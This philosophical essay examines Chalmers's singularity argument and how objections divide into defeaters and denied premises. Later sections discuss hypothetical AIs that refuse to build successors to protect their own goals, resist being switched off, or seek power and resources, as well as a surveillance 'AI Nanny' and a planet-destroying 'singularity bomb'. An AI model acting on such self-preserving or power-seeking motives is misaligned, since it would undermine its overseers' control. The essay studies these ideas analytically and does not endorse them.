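# Defeaters and denied premises in the singularity argument

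## What does the singularity argument claim, and what does "absent defeaters" add?

The technological singularity, or intelligence explosion, is a hypothetical event in which machines become more intelligent than people and then design successors more intelligent than themselves, and so on, until the best machine is far more intelligent than any human. The idea dates from the 1960s, but for decades it circulated mostly in popular books, science fiction and internet forums, and academic philosophers paid it little attention. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the reasoning as a numbered argument, so that opponents would have to name the premise they reject.

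Chalmers concludes only that superintelligent machines are coming "absent defeaters". The qualification matters because it separates two objections that are easy to confuse. A critic may point to something that would stop the process, such as a nuclear war or a worldwide ban, but this would not refute the argument. Or a critic may think a premise is false, for instance because each generation of machines would improve on the last by less and less. If the gains did shrink steeply enough, the argument would fail.

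### Good's reasoning

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better than humans at that too, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, which would make the first one "the last invention that man need ever make".

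As Chalmers spells out the argument, a machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, it is one of the machines that humans can design, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. If every machine "does what it is capable of", the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

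That last condition matters because Good's reasoning concerns what machines would be able to do, and a machine able to build a successor may not build one. Someone may switch it off, or it may lack the motivation or the electricity. Chalmers makes this condition explicit by referring to defeaters.

Good also hedged his forecast, but with a probability. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, which counted against his forecast. A condition such as "absent defeaters" excludes one class of possibilities from the forecast and need not make the forecaster any less confident.

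Chalmers separates Good's idea from the speed explosion, which often accompanies it. If computers double in speed every two years, and computers take over designing computers, then the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. If intelligence also rose by 10% at every step, there would be infinitely many generations within four years (2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4). That is presumably physically impossible, but Chalmers does not need it, since he uses "singularity" only for Good's recursive process, with or without a speed explosion and with no infinities. He also stipulates that running faster does not by itself make a system more intelligent.

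### Three levels, four lines

The argument needs some vocabulary. Chalmers defines three levels:

- **AI** is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The definitions presuppose that intelligence is something one can compare across very different systems, an assumption Chalmers first grants himself and later tries to do without. In its short form the argument has two premises. There will be AI+; and if there is AI+, AI++ will follow. Hence there will be AI++. The longer form splits the first premise in two and adds the qualifications:

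1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.
4. So before too long, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters", so it also means within centuries, perhaps one more than "before long". These timescales are deliberately loose. Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who introduced the term "singularity", had predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers, writing in 2010, said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance that it would arrive before 2100 at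 somewhat over one half.

The time clauses are loose, but they still exclude some slow growth in intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion is too weak to matter because human intelligence is rising anyway, with average IQ scores going up by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect) and culture developing as well. Chalmers, in a 2012 reply to commentators also titled *The Singularity*, answered that three points a decade makes 90 points in 300 years, which might be enough for AI+ but is nowhere near the distance from mouse to human. He saw little reason to think that economic and cultural growth would cover the rest in time.

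### Where the hedge enters

Chalmers calls line 1 the equivalence premise, line 2 the extension premise and line 3 the amplification premise. He argues for each separately, and these arguments show what "absent defeaters" is for more exactly than the four lines do.

His main support for the equivalence premise is brain emulation, meaning a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. He argues that the brain is a machine, that we will have the capacity to emulate it within centuries, and that an emulation would be AI. (He also argues that if blind evolution could produce human-level intelligence, human designers should manage it faster, but by 2012 he gave this argument only a secondary role.) These claims establish only that we will be *able* to make AI. To conclude that there will be AI, he adds that, absent defeaters, systems exercise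 the relevant capacities, which he regards as true by definition.

The argument for the extension premise relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that can easily be improved to yield more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not obviously extendible, and neither is brain emulation, since past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible. If an extendible method produces AI, we will soon be able to extend the method, and doing so will yield AI+. As before, the argument establishes only that we will have this capacity, and the conclusion that we will use it depends on the absence of defeaters.

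The amplification premise uses Good's reasoning that each machine significantly more intelligent than its maker can make something significantly more intelligent than anything its maker could. This depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers says it is true by definition that each machine will exercise this capacity absent defeaters, but that each machine's having the capacity is a substantive claim, and this is the claim he expects opponents to attack.

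Each of the three premises combines a claim that some system will be able to do something with an inference that it will do it. "Absent defeaters" qualifies only the inference and does not weaken the claim about ability.

### What a defeater is

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems, whether people or machines, "from manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems". His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war might set technology back enormously. We, or the machines that come after us, might decide that a singularity would be bad and block the research.

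Behind the definition stands a simple view of capacities, which he gives in a footnote. If someone has the capacity to do a thing, is sufficiently motivated to do it and is in reasonably favourable circumstances, that person will do it. A capacity can therefore go unused because the motivation is lacking or because the circumstances are bad, and Chalmers speaks accordingly of motivational and situational defeaters. (He admits that the line between bad circumstances and a missing capacity is blurry.)

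Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that definition would make the conclusion "near-trivial". It would amount to the claim that there will be a singularity unless something prevents one.

Chalmers's narrower definition of a defeater keeps the claim from being one that its firmest opponents could accept without changing their minds. Under the broad definition, anything that would prevent a singularity counts as a defeater. A sceptic who believes that evolution has already pushed human brains to the highest intelligence physically possible could then agree that absent defeaters there will be superintelligence, because that ceiling would be a defeater. So could a dualist who thinks no machine will ever match a human being. Under Chalmers's definition, neither can accept the claim. A ceiling on intelligence is not a defeater in his sense,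 because it does not stop anyone from exercising a capacity to build more intelligent systems. It means that nobody has that capacity in the first place.

The condition "absent defeaters" means that Chalmers's conclusion is no longer a forecast. Chalmers says that nothing internal to artificial intelligence can rule out wars or bans, and that one would have to argue about their likelihood on other grounds. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad sets out to refute an unconditional version, that self-improving machines will soon exceed ordinary human intelligence by several orders of magnitude. A war that permanently ended all computer research would make that hypothesis false but would not affect the credibility of Chalmers's conclusion.

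Two exchanges from 2012 show how this works. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested, among other things, that disease, environmental destruction or weapons may wipe us out before any singularity. Chalmers replied "Perhaps so, perhaps not" and was content with the limited conclusion. The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued that improvements from one machine to the next would shrink towards a limit. Chalmers could not answer this objection in the same way and had to defend the amplification premise itself.

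### Three ways for an explosion to fail

The same division is clearer in a second version of the argument, which Chalmers built for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. This version replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have G. Programming ability might be an example. H is a capacity we care about, perhaps a kind of reasoning, and it is correlated with G in that a large enough rise in G will always bring some rise in H.

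Suppose we can create a system with δ times our level of G, where δ is greater than 1. Because G is self-amplifying, that system can create one with at least δ times its own level, and after *n* generations the level is at least δⁿ times ours. A hundredfold increase takes log 100 / log δ generations, or 49 if each step gains 10%. H rises along with G. These increases happen only if each system in the chain makes the next one.

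Chalmers summarizes the analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". For each term, he names an obstacle that could make it fail.

**Structural obstacles** are reasons why no interesting capacity amplifies itself. Humans might already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence. Or higher levels might exist, but we are not clever enough to build anything that reaches them, which Chalmers calls a failure of takeoff. Or the gains might shrink from one generation to the next, which he regards as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle.

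**Correlation obstacles** arise if one capacity grows explosively but the other capacities we care about don't grow with it. Machines might become excellent programmers and remain mediocre at science, peacemaking or warfare. Chalmers treats the extent of the correlations as an open question. He adds that G need not correlate directly with a given capacity, as long as it correlates with the ability to create systems that have that capacity. For example, a brilliant designer need not be happy to design happy systems.

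**Manifestation obstacles** are the defeaters, cases where the capacities exist but nobody uses them or something prevents their use. Chalmers's situational defeaters include global war, an accident with self-replicating nanotechnology, and shortages of energy or money. His motivational defeaters include people losing interest in building AI+ as it comes closer and governments forbidding it. AI+ systems may also decline to create successors, either because their designers built them that way or because they conclude that successors are not in their interest. A laboratory subject to a ban might see it as a circumstance rather than a motive, but Chalmers classes it as motivational, presumably because it comes from someone's opposition. He doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed the matter with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the US government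 would not try to prevent AI+, for fear that a foreign power would build it first.

"Absent defeaters" excludes only manifestation obstacles, such as wars, shortages, bans and changes of heart. Even without these obstacles, the argument requires that a self-amplifying capacity exists and that the capacities we care about come with it. If either requirement fails, superintelligence might not arise even in the absence of defeaters, in which case the conclusion is false.

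Chalmers thinks manifestation obstacles are the most serious of the three kinds, and motivational defeaters the most likely of all. His conclusion therefore sets aside the possibility that worries him most, which is slightly awkward for him. The conclusion still has content, since many people deny the claims about capacity. But anyone who wants to know whether a singularity will actually happen has to consider much more than the argument's four lines.

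Even sympathetic readers have confused structural obstacles with defeaters. In his *Introduction* to the journal issue devoted to the article, Uziel Awret (2012) reproduces the definition of a defeater correctly, but a few pages later he attributes to two commentators the view that "structural defeaters" are more likely than motivational ones. Chalmers's scheme has no structural defeaters, because a defeater presupposes that the capacity exists, and a structural obstacle is a reason to think it doesn't.

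The word "defeater" is easy to misread here because philosophers mostly use it for something else. In epistemology, the theory of knowledge, a defeater is what takes away a person's justification for a belief. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives the example of spooning from a bowl marked "sugar" and then finding that your coffee tastes of salt, which defeats your justification for believing the bowl contains sugar. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* explains the two kinds that John Pollock made standard. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief false, as when Mary believes she sees a sheep and the owner of the field tells her he has none. An undercutting defeater undermines the support for the belief, as when widgets look red but a supervisor mentions that red lamps are shining on them. Chalmers's defeaters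 act on events, not beliefs, so a war would be one even if nobody had seen it coming. Solid evidence of a ceiling on intelligence would be a defeater for belief in the singularity in the epistemologist's sense, because it counts against a premise, but it would not be a defeater in Chalmers's sense.

The table below draws on both the article and the reply, and uses "premise" to mean one of the first three lines of the longer argument. One entry covers the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, who argued that brains, and the evolution that produced them, may be too complex for anyone to reproduce in the time allowed.

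| Objection | Where Chalmers puts it |
|---|---|
| Human thought involves something that no artificial system can reproduce | Against premise 1 |
| Brains and their evolution are too complex to reproduce in time (Plotnitsky) | Against premise 1; he answers that centuries are enough |
| Humans are already at or near the limit of intelligence | Structural obstacle; against premise 2 |
| Humans cannot create anything more intelligent than themselves | Structural obstacle (failure of takeoff); against premise 2 |
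| Gains shrink with each generation (McDermott) | Structural obstacle (diminishing returns); against premise 3 |
| One capacity explodes and the important ones do not follow | Correlation obstacle |
| War or another catastrophe comes first (Prinz) | Situational defeater |
| Energy or money runs out | Situational defeater, though he allows that one might class it as a missing capacity |
| People or machines choose not to build successors | Motivational defeater |
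| Governments or AI+ systems prevent further development | Motivational defeater |

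## What separates a defeater from a denied premise?

Two people can agree that nobody will have built AI+ by the year 2300 and still disagree about Chalmers's argument. Suppose one expects governments to forbid the research, while the other thinks that nothing could be more intelligent than a human being. The first expects a defeater, and only the second denies a premise. An objection should therefore be classified by the critic's reason for expecting the singularity not to happen.

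The view of capacities in Chalmers's footnote supplies a way to do this. With C for capacity, M for sufficient motivation, F for reasonably favourable circumstances and D for the deed, the view is:

C and M and F → D

We can test an objection to one of the three steps (to AI, from AI to AI+, or from AI+ to AI++) by supposing that M and F hold, with nothing else changed, and asking whether the critic's reason would still stop the step.

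1. If the step fails anyway, C must be missing, because with all three in place the step would happen. The critic is denying a premise.
2. If the step succeeds in time, the critic had only a reason to expect M or F to be missing. The critic has named a defeater.
3. If the step succeeds but misses the deadline in the premise, the critic is contradicting the time clause. The premise is then false as written, though a version with a longer deadline might be true.

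The third result of this capacity test concerns speed. Chalmers admits that his formal argument for the last step yields a sequence of improving machines without showing that the sequence is quick. To get "soon after", he adds that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than our brains. Someone could reject only that addition. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. At one year per generation, that is about half a century, which fits "within decades". At ten years per generation, it is nearly five centuries, and premise 3 is false even though every machine in the chain improved on its maker.

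However, a delay need not contradict the time clause. A moratorium that delays AI+ by sixty years is a temporary defeater, because without the moratorium there would be no delay.

When we suppose M and F, the motivation has to extend to everyone whose refusal could stop the step, including the designers of the previous generation. Chalmers considers building AI systems with deliberately limited abilities, good at the tasks we need help with but lacking autonomy, and remarks that any explosion involving them would be limited too. This restriction is a motivational defeater that took effect one generation earlier, though it looks like a failure of premise 3 because such a machine might be unable to design a successor however much it wanted one. Its designers could have built a less restricted machine and chose not to. If we suppose that they were motivated too, the step succeeds.

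The favourable circumstances must not supply the ability itself. If they could include finding a complete blueprint for AI++ in the street, nobody would ever fail for lack of capacity.

### A war, a ban and a ceiling

Chalmers gives nuclear war as an example of a defeater, but it doesn't fit his definition neatly. It seems like a defeater because, if there were peace, a critic who had predicted a war would have no reason left to doubt the step. But Chalmers defines a defeater as something that stops systems from exercising a capacity, and he says nuclear war might set back the capacity itself. A war next year would come before anyone could emulate a brain, so there would be no capacity for it to block. Also, one premise of his emulation argument is that we will have this capacity before long, and he doesn't qualify it with "absent defeaters". A war that ended neuroscience for a thousand years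 would make that premise false.

Taken literally, then, the definition makes an early nuclear war a reason to reject a premise, which is surely not what he intends. One repair is to count the capacity to acquire a capacity. Given time, people today can learn how to emulate brains, and a war would stop them. The capacity test classifies the war correctly as long as we suppose peace from now until the deadline, because people would then develop the capacity and use it.

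A legal ban is easier to classify as a defeater, because the laboratories would go ahead if lawmakers favoured the research. It makes no difference whether the ban counts as a hostile circumstance or as somebody's contrary motivation, since the test excludes both. The strength of the reasons for the ban does not matter either, because evidence that AI+ would be dangerous is not evidence that it is impossible. People who campaign for a ban normally accept the premises they might seem to be attacking, since there would be little point in banning something that nobody could build.

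The same goes for people who hesitate when no law requires it. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a meeting that the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI held in October 2026. One working group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to start recursive self-improvement, Good's process of AI systems designing better AI systems. One person could not imagine a reasonable list and dropped out. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from reducing weaknesses in computer security to deeply understanding how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity, and included a guarantee that the AI would not launch probes into space and seize most of the universe.

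These conditions all bear on whether people should be willing to start, so each unmet condition is a potential motivational defeater. Conitzer also mentions that the process might fizzle out and leave us with somewhat better AI, but nothing of a different kind. If that happened even though everybody was willing and well supplied, a premise would be false.

Some people at the meeting compared the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody pressed the button but each party does better by pressing it. Others there rejected the comparison. If the comparison is right, M can hold even if everyone regrets the race, because people count as sufficiently motivated for the test if they would press the button, whatever they wish the others would do.

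A ceiling at human intelligence, unlike a war or a ban, would make premise 2 false. Even if every laboratory wanted AI+ and had peace, money and legal permission, none could produce it, because no intelligence above ours would be possible. The ceiling would not affect premise 1, since machines could still equal us.

Chalmers distinguishes this absolute ceiling from a local maximum, where higher levels exist but no easy path leads to them from systems like us, much as every small step from the top of a foothill leads down. He thinks a local maximum is unlikely to hold us back for long, because intelligence can vary along an enormous number of dimensions, which leaves many possible paths, and because designers can spot a promising distant region and jump directly to it. If no path is open to us, the verdict is the same as for the absolute ceiling. If the only path is long and roundabout, willing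 and well-supplied designers would still get there, but late, so the objection is only to the words "soon after".

A mistaken belief in a ceiling, unlike a real ceiling, can be a defeater. Suppose researchers wrongly conclude that nothing can exceed human intelligence, and they stop trying. Motivated researchers would have succeeded, so discouragement prevented AI+. This world might look just like one with a real ceiling, with no AI+ and nobody working on it.

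### Too broad and too narrow

It is easy to get the definition of a defeater wrong in two opposite ways. One is to read "absent defeaters" as "unless something gets in the way", which makes the argument look like a cheat of the form "X is true, unless something makes X false". A ceiling on intelligence would get in the way, but it is not a defeater, so anyone who believes in such a ceiling has to reject a premise.

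The other mistake is to limit defeaters to global catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid impact. This leaves out bans, loss of interest and machines that decline to build successors, which would then have to count against the premises. A well-enforced treaty would refute the argument, and its defenders would have to claim that only a catastrophe will ever stop AI research. Chalmers does not claim this, and he expects motivational defeaters to be the most likely kind.

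### Where a capacity ends

The capacity test is weakest at F, because Chalmers concedes that the line between bad circumstances and a missing capacity is blurry. Resource shortages are the main borderline case. He says the blurriness will not matter much for his purposes, but it does matter for sorting, since the same shortage could be either a defeater or a reason to reject a premise.

Philosophers of action distinguish general ability from specific ability. A pianist in a room without a piano has the general ability to play, which consists in her training and skill, but lacks the specific ability, which also requires an instrument and an opportunity. If "capacity" meant specific ability, every bad circumstance would remove it. A laboratory without electricity, for example, would lack the capacity to train anything. There would then be no situational defeaters, and even a war would count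 against the premises. So Chalmers must mean something closer to general ability.

His formal definitions support the same conclusion. He measures the self-amplifying capacity G by a function from cognitive systems to positive numbers. He defines a second function, G′, where G′(x) is the highest level of G that system x has the capacity to create. Both functions take only the system as input, with no variable for surroundings such as the power grid or the law. G′(x) must therefore be the same in wartime as in peace, so it cannot represent an ability that varies with x's surroundings.

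A drawback of general ability is that it can be hard to tell whether a system has it. As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI system to train from scratch as large a language model as it could in its current environment. Given only this one prompt, with no real detail, the system trained a small model. On request, it then tried all kinds of improvements, apparently with some success. The new model was nowhere near as capable as the system that built it. Conitzer attributes this to scale, which matters a great deal for such models and is limited by the computing power an ordinary user gets.

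Because F did not hold, the experiment cannot show whether the system lacked the general ability to build something better than itself or only lacked the computers. Supposing unlimited computers instead does not help much, because a system with no new ideas might then succeed by sheer size, and one would hesitate to credit that success to its capacity as a designer.

A mask keeps a disposition from showing without removing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* retells a 1960s example from the philosophers Canfield and Lehrer. A thread breaks if its load exceeds its tensile strength, unless a magnet cancels the effect of the weight. The magnet leaves the thread as weak as before, so the thread breaks once someone takes the magnet away. But if someone braids a strand of steel into the thread, it no longer has the disposition to break under that load.

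In a doubtful case, one can ask what would happen if the obstacle were removed. If a government lifts a ban, the researchers can go back to work, so the ban was a mask. If engineers train an AI+ not to want successors, it still has the skill to design them. If they had trained that skill out of it, there would be no ability left to unmask. A long war is an intermediate case. At first it only interrupts the research, but once it has scattered the researchers and burned the libraries, peace alone would not restore the ability, because people would have to relearn what they knew.

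### Exceptions with causes of their own

Philosophers of science have discussed a similar problem with *ceteris paribus* laws, generalizations that hold "other things being equal". The law of demand is a standard example. If demand for a good rises and supply stays the same, the price rises, but there are exceptions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the problem, such laws seem false without the hedge, and with it they seem untestable and unclear in meaning. The philosophers John Earman and John Roberts (1999) say that the best we can do is add "unless something interferes", and they see little hope of a finite description of everything that would count as interference. Canfield and Lehrer had already argued that any attempt to spell out the hedge leads to further hedges without end.

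Chalmers's clause improves on "unless something interferes" by specifying that the interference must stop systems from exercising a capacity they have. He therefore does not need a complete list of possible defeaters, such as wars, laws and changes of heart. His approach resembles what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the dispositional account, on which a hedged law is true if the systems it covers have the disposition it attributes to them, whatever they actually do. On this account, the hedged conclusion amounts to an unhedged claim about what a chain of intelligent systems would be able to do.

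Some philosophers read hedged laws differently, taking "other things being equal, As are Bs" to mean that As are normally Bs. That reading would not suit Chalmers because it would turn his conclusion back into a forecast, which would be wrong if societies normally ban technologies that frighten them.

The dispositional account has a drawback, though. Peter Lipton points out in *All Else Being Equal* that many hedged laws seem to have no instances. Planets move in ellipses, other things being equal, but no actual planet does, because the others pull on it. Similarly, if defeaters always intervene, nobody will ever observe an intelligence explosion, and a determined believer could keep blaming one defeater after another.

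Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a restriction on such excuses in 1995. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes their view, anyone who asserts a hedged law implicitly promises to be able to cite the factor responsible whenever the law fails. The factor must also be independent, meaning that it explains something besides the failure. A ban meets this requirement because it explains not only the absence of AI+ but also why chip orders have fallen and why prosecutors are visiting laboratories. A mysterious resistance invoked only because AI+ has not appeared does not meet it.

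The requirement that each exception have an independent cause is too easy to satisfy by itself. Take the "law" that, other things being equal, it rains on people who whistle. On dry days a meteorologist can always explain the lack of rain by air pressure, which also explains many other things. The "law" therefore meets the requirement, even though whistling has no capacity to bring on rain. So looking for an independent factor cannot replace asking whether the capacity exists. The search is informative only once there is some reason to believe in the capacity.

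### When intelligence produces the obstacle

Some of the obstacles on Chalmers's list would come from the machines themselves. AI+ systems might decline to build successors, or artificial systems might cause disasters that stop technological progress.

The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, develops the first possibility at length. He argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to, the same reasons people have to be wary of machines more capable than themselves. (He adds that words such as "fear" can be metaphors here, since his argument only needs the machines to act as if they had such reasons.) He borrows three assumptions from the literature on AI risk: any goal can go with any level of capability; a capable system will usually find it useful to preserve itself and to gather power and resources, whatever its goal; and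 it is hard to give a system exactly the goals one wants.

His example is a machine, AI1, that makes paper clips and considers building a more capable machine, AI2, with the same goal. If each gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, AI1 would be creating a stronger rival for the world's metal. AI1 could avoid this by tying both machines to a shared measure of success. But machines often learn a goal slightly different from the one their training rewards. AI1 may have come to value bending metal into clips, because bending earned it rewards. AI2 may discover casting and come to value that. AI2 would make more paper clips, but AI1 would still have reason to regard it as a failure that uses up metal AI1 could have bent.

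Salib argues that whether a machine holds back depends on the order in which three abilities emerge: improving itself, recognizing the danger, and aligning the improved version with its own goals. In three of the six possible orders, alignment comes before recognition of the danger, and self-improvement runs to the limit as soon as it is possible. In the other three, there is a pause, which could be very long or indefinite. Salib thinks that recognizing the danger is the easiest of the three abilities and alignment the hardest. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human-level capabilities, at least if the AIs get to decide.

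The economist Joshua Gans modelled an AI's incentives earlier, in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Gans assumed that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals, such as accumulating power. Salib notes that the model also rules out a solution to the alignment problem, and he tries to do without both assumptions.

On the capacity test, a machine that holds back for such reasons is a motivational defeater, because it would build the successor if it were willing to take the risk and its abilities stayed the same. Salib says his argument does not depend on self-improvement being impossible, or even difficult. The length of the pause does not change the classification, because a willing machine would have built the successor within decades. The exception among the six orders is the one in which a machine recognizes the danger, then solves alignment,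 and only afterwards learns how to improve itself. It spends its last wait unable to improve itself, so motivation does not explain that wait.

A case can also be made for the opposite verdict. Pietroski and Rey require only that the interfering factor explain something besides the failure, and a machine's concern for its goals would explain other behaviour, such as resistance to being switched off. But one could also require that the factor arise independently of the premise's starting condition, which in premise 3 is "if there is AI+". If being an AI+ leads a system to refuse, the obstacle is not independent of that condition. Similarly, if a drug were said to cure an infection "absent death", but the drug itself killed the patients, few people would accept that it works and that the deaths are merely defeaters. Under this stricter requirement, which one might call the independence test,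 the reluctant AI+ counts against premise 3.

The independence test is hard to apply cleanly to Salib's account. He thinks roughly human-level intelligence is more than enough to recognize the danger. The reluctance would then not come from the extra intelligence that separates AI+ from AI, and it would bear on premise 2 as much as on premise 3 (although humans might still build AI+ without any help from AIs). Recognizing the danger is also not enough to stop anyone, since people recognize it and keep building, perhaps because they are caught in an arms race. Salib expects AIs to avoid such a race, citing findings in game theory that suggest they can cooperate more easily than humans. So the obstacle also depends on particular goals, unsolved alignment and successful cooperation. It is not obvious how much of an obstacle can come from intelligence before it stops being independent.

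The capacity test requires us to suppose that the machine is willing while its intelligence stays the same, which may not be possible. Awret describes a distinction between Humean views, on which a system's values are largely independent of its intelligence, and Kantian views, on which reason can revise them. Salib's assumption that any goal can go with any level of capability is Humean in this sense, so it permits the supposition. On a strong Kantian view, an intelligent enough system might be bound to see that it should not create successors, and bound to act accordingly. Supposing it willing would then mean supposing it less intelligent, which the test does not allow.

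A singularity could still occur if one machine refuses to create successors but another is willing. Chalmers considers the reply that a single AI+ that greatly values creating successors would make a singularity inevitable. He thinks this may well be correct if that system is the first AI+, but if it comes later, other AI+ systems may keep it under control. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed that humans deliberately build such a controller. Awret quotes his description of an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system with powers of surveillance that would either prevent the singularity forever or delay it until humanity understands how to bring it about in a positive way. The Nanny is plainly active prevention under the capacity test. The independence test is inconclusive, because the Nanny has to be an AI+ but would exist because people chose to build it.

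Disasters that machines cause raise the same problem for situational defeaters. The most difficult case is what Chalmers calls a "singularity bomb", an AI+ designed with the primary aim of destroying the planet. Its secondary aim is to create ever more intelligent systems with the same aims until it succeeds. Such a machine has both the capacity and the motivation to build successors. The chain ends when the planet is destroyed, possibly a few generations before AI++. Under the capacity test, the destruction counts as a disaster like any other, but under the independence test it does not, because the machines' growing intelligence caused it.

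Jesse Prinz argues that the likelihood of a singularity itself creates an obstacle to one. His argument, as Chalmers reports it, starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. If a singularity is likely, one has probably happened already. Superintelligent beings will create many more simulated minds than there are unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated ourselves. Our creators are then likely to destroy us before we reach AI++ and become a threat to them.

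Chalmers classes this destruction as a catastrophe, and therefore as one of his defeaters. He does the same with the weapons and diseases that Prinz also mentioned and says no more about them, but he disputes this prediction. He suggests that superintelligent beings will probably run millions of simulated universes at once and collect the statistics at the end, so most simulations would have no observer. The danger to the simulators is leakage, in which something inside a simulation affects the world outside, and this danger is greatest when someone is observing. With safeguards against leakage, the simulators would have little reason to fear the unobserved simulations, and our future would be safe from the simulators.

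Understandably, he did not fall back on the hedge. If Prinz were right, every reason to believe the premises would also be a reason to expect the defeater. The conclusion would remain true, but it would mean only that there will be AI++ unless the approach of AI++ prevents it. Under the capacity test, critics such as Salib and Prinz cannot refute the premises in any of these cases, however good their arguments are, but we may learn very little about the future from the conclusion.

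The independence test arguably has worse consequences. A ban on AI research would very probably be a response to progress in AI, as would the disinclination that Chalmers imagines setting in as the event draws closer. A war between countries racing to build AI+ first might be one too. Anyone who applies the test consistently has to count all of these against the premises. The only defeaters left would be asteroids, natural pandemics and wars about something else, and a treaty would again refute the argument. The truth of the premises would also depend on what legislators, companies and machines will want, which the arguments for them do not address because they concern brains, extendible methods and design ability. The capacity test keeps the two subjects apart, and it still leaves room for the critic who thinks that advances in intelligence will always create their own obstacles. That critic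 can accept the hedged conclusion and add that the defeaters are certain to occur.

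## Is "human-level AI will never arrive" a denied premise?

Someone who says human-level AI will never arrive may or may not be rejecting premise 1, the claim that before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI. It depends on their reason.

- **AI is impossible.** This denies premise 1.
- **AI is possible, but people will never be able to build it.** This also denies premise 1, which Chalmers supports with claims about our own capacities.
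- **People could build AI, but not for thousands of years.** This denies premise 1 only because of the words "before long".
- **People could build AI within centuries, but they will never try, or somebody will stop them.** This names a defeater, so premise 1 can still be true.
- **People will build machines that do whatever humans do, but the machines won't really be intelligent.** This doesn't contradict premise 1, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

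Critics don't always make clear which of these they mean. A good way to find out is to ask which line they reject in Chalmers's two arguments for premise 1.

### The emulation argument

The main argument runs as follows:

The human brain is a machine, and before long we will have the capacity to emulate it. If we emulate it, there will be AI. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, as the parts of every other organ seem to do. He bases line (ii) on the claim that we can simulate physical processes as closely as we like and on the steady progress of biology. Line (iii) is close to true by definition, since an emulation behaves approximately as a brain does and he counts anything that behaves that way as intelligent.

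The philosopher J. R. Lucas rejected line (i) in 1961. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic has some true sentence it cannot prove. Lucas thought that a human could see that the sentence is true, and that humans therefore surpass any machine. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose rejected line (ii) because they held that no computational machine could emulate human thought.

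Chalmers thinks all three are mistaken, but he also replies that an AI need not be a computer. Penrose allows that the brain is a mechanical system that exploits quantum processes no algorithm can capture. Dreyfus's view also allows for a mechanical brain that works below the level of explicit symbols and rules. In either case, engineers could perhaps build a device that uses the same processes.

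This reply is enough to answer the claim that AI is impossible, but it weakens the case that AI will arrive "before long". If Penrose is right, simulating the brain on a computer won't work, and we can infer little from progress in computing about when anyone could build the quantum device instead.

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block reject line (iii), arguing that a perfect emulation of a brain might still have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but for this argument he stipulates that intelligence consists of behaviour (a system's physical outputs) and dispositions to behave. Premise 1 would then still be true even if Searle were right about every machine ever built. The conclusion still matters under this stipulation, because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything.

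The objection Chalmers takes most seriously comes from Cartesian dualism, the view that the mind is not physical and yet influences the brain. If nonphysical processes help produce our behaviour, and nobody can emulate or recreate them, human-level AI may be impossible. He has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this strong form of it. Even if consciousness affects behaviour, he thinks a machine could probably reproduce its effects, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

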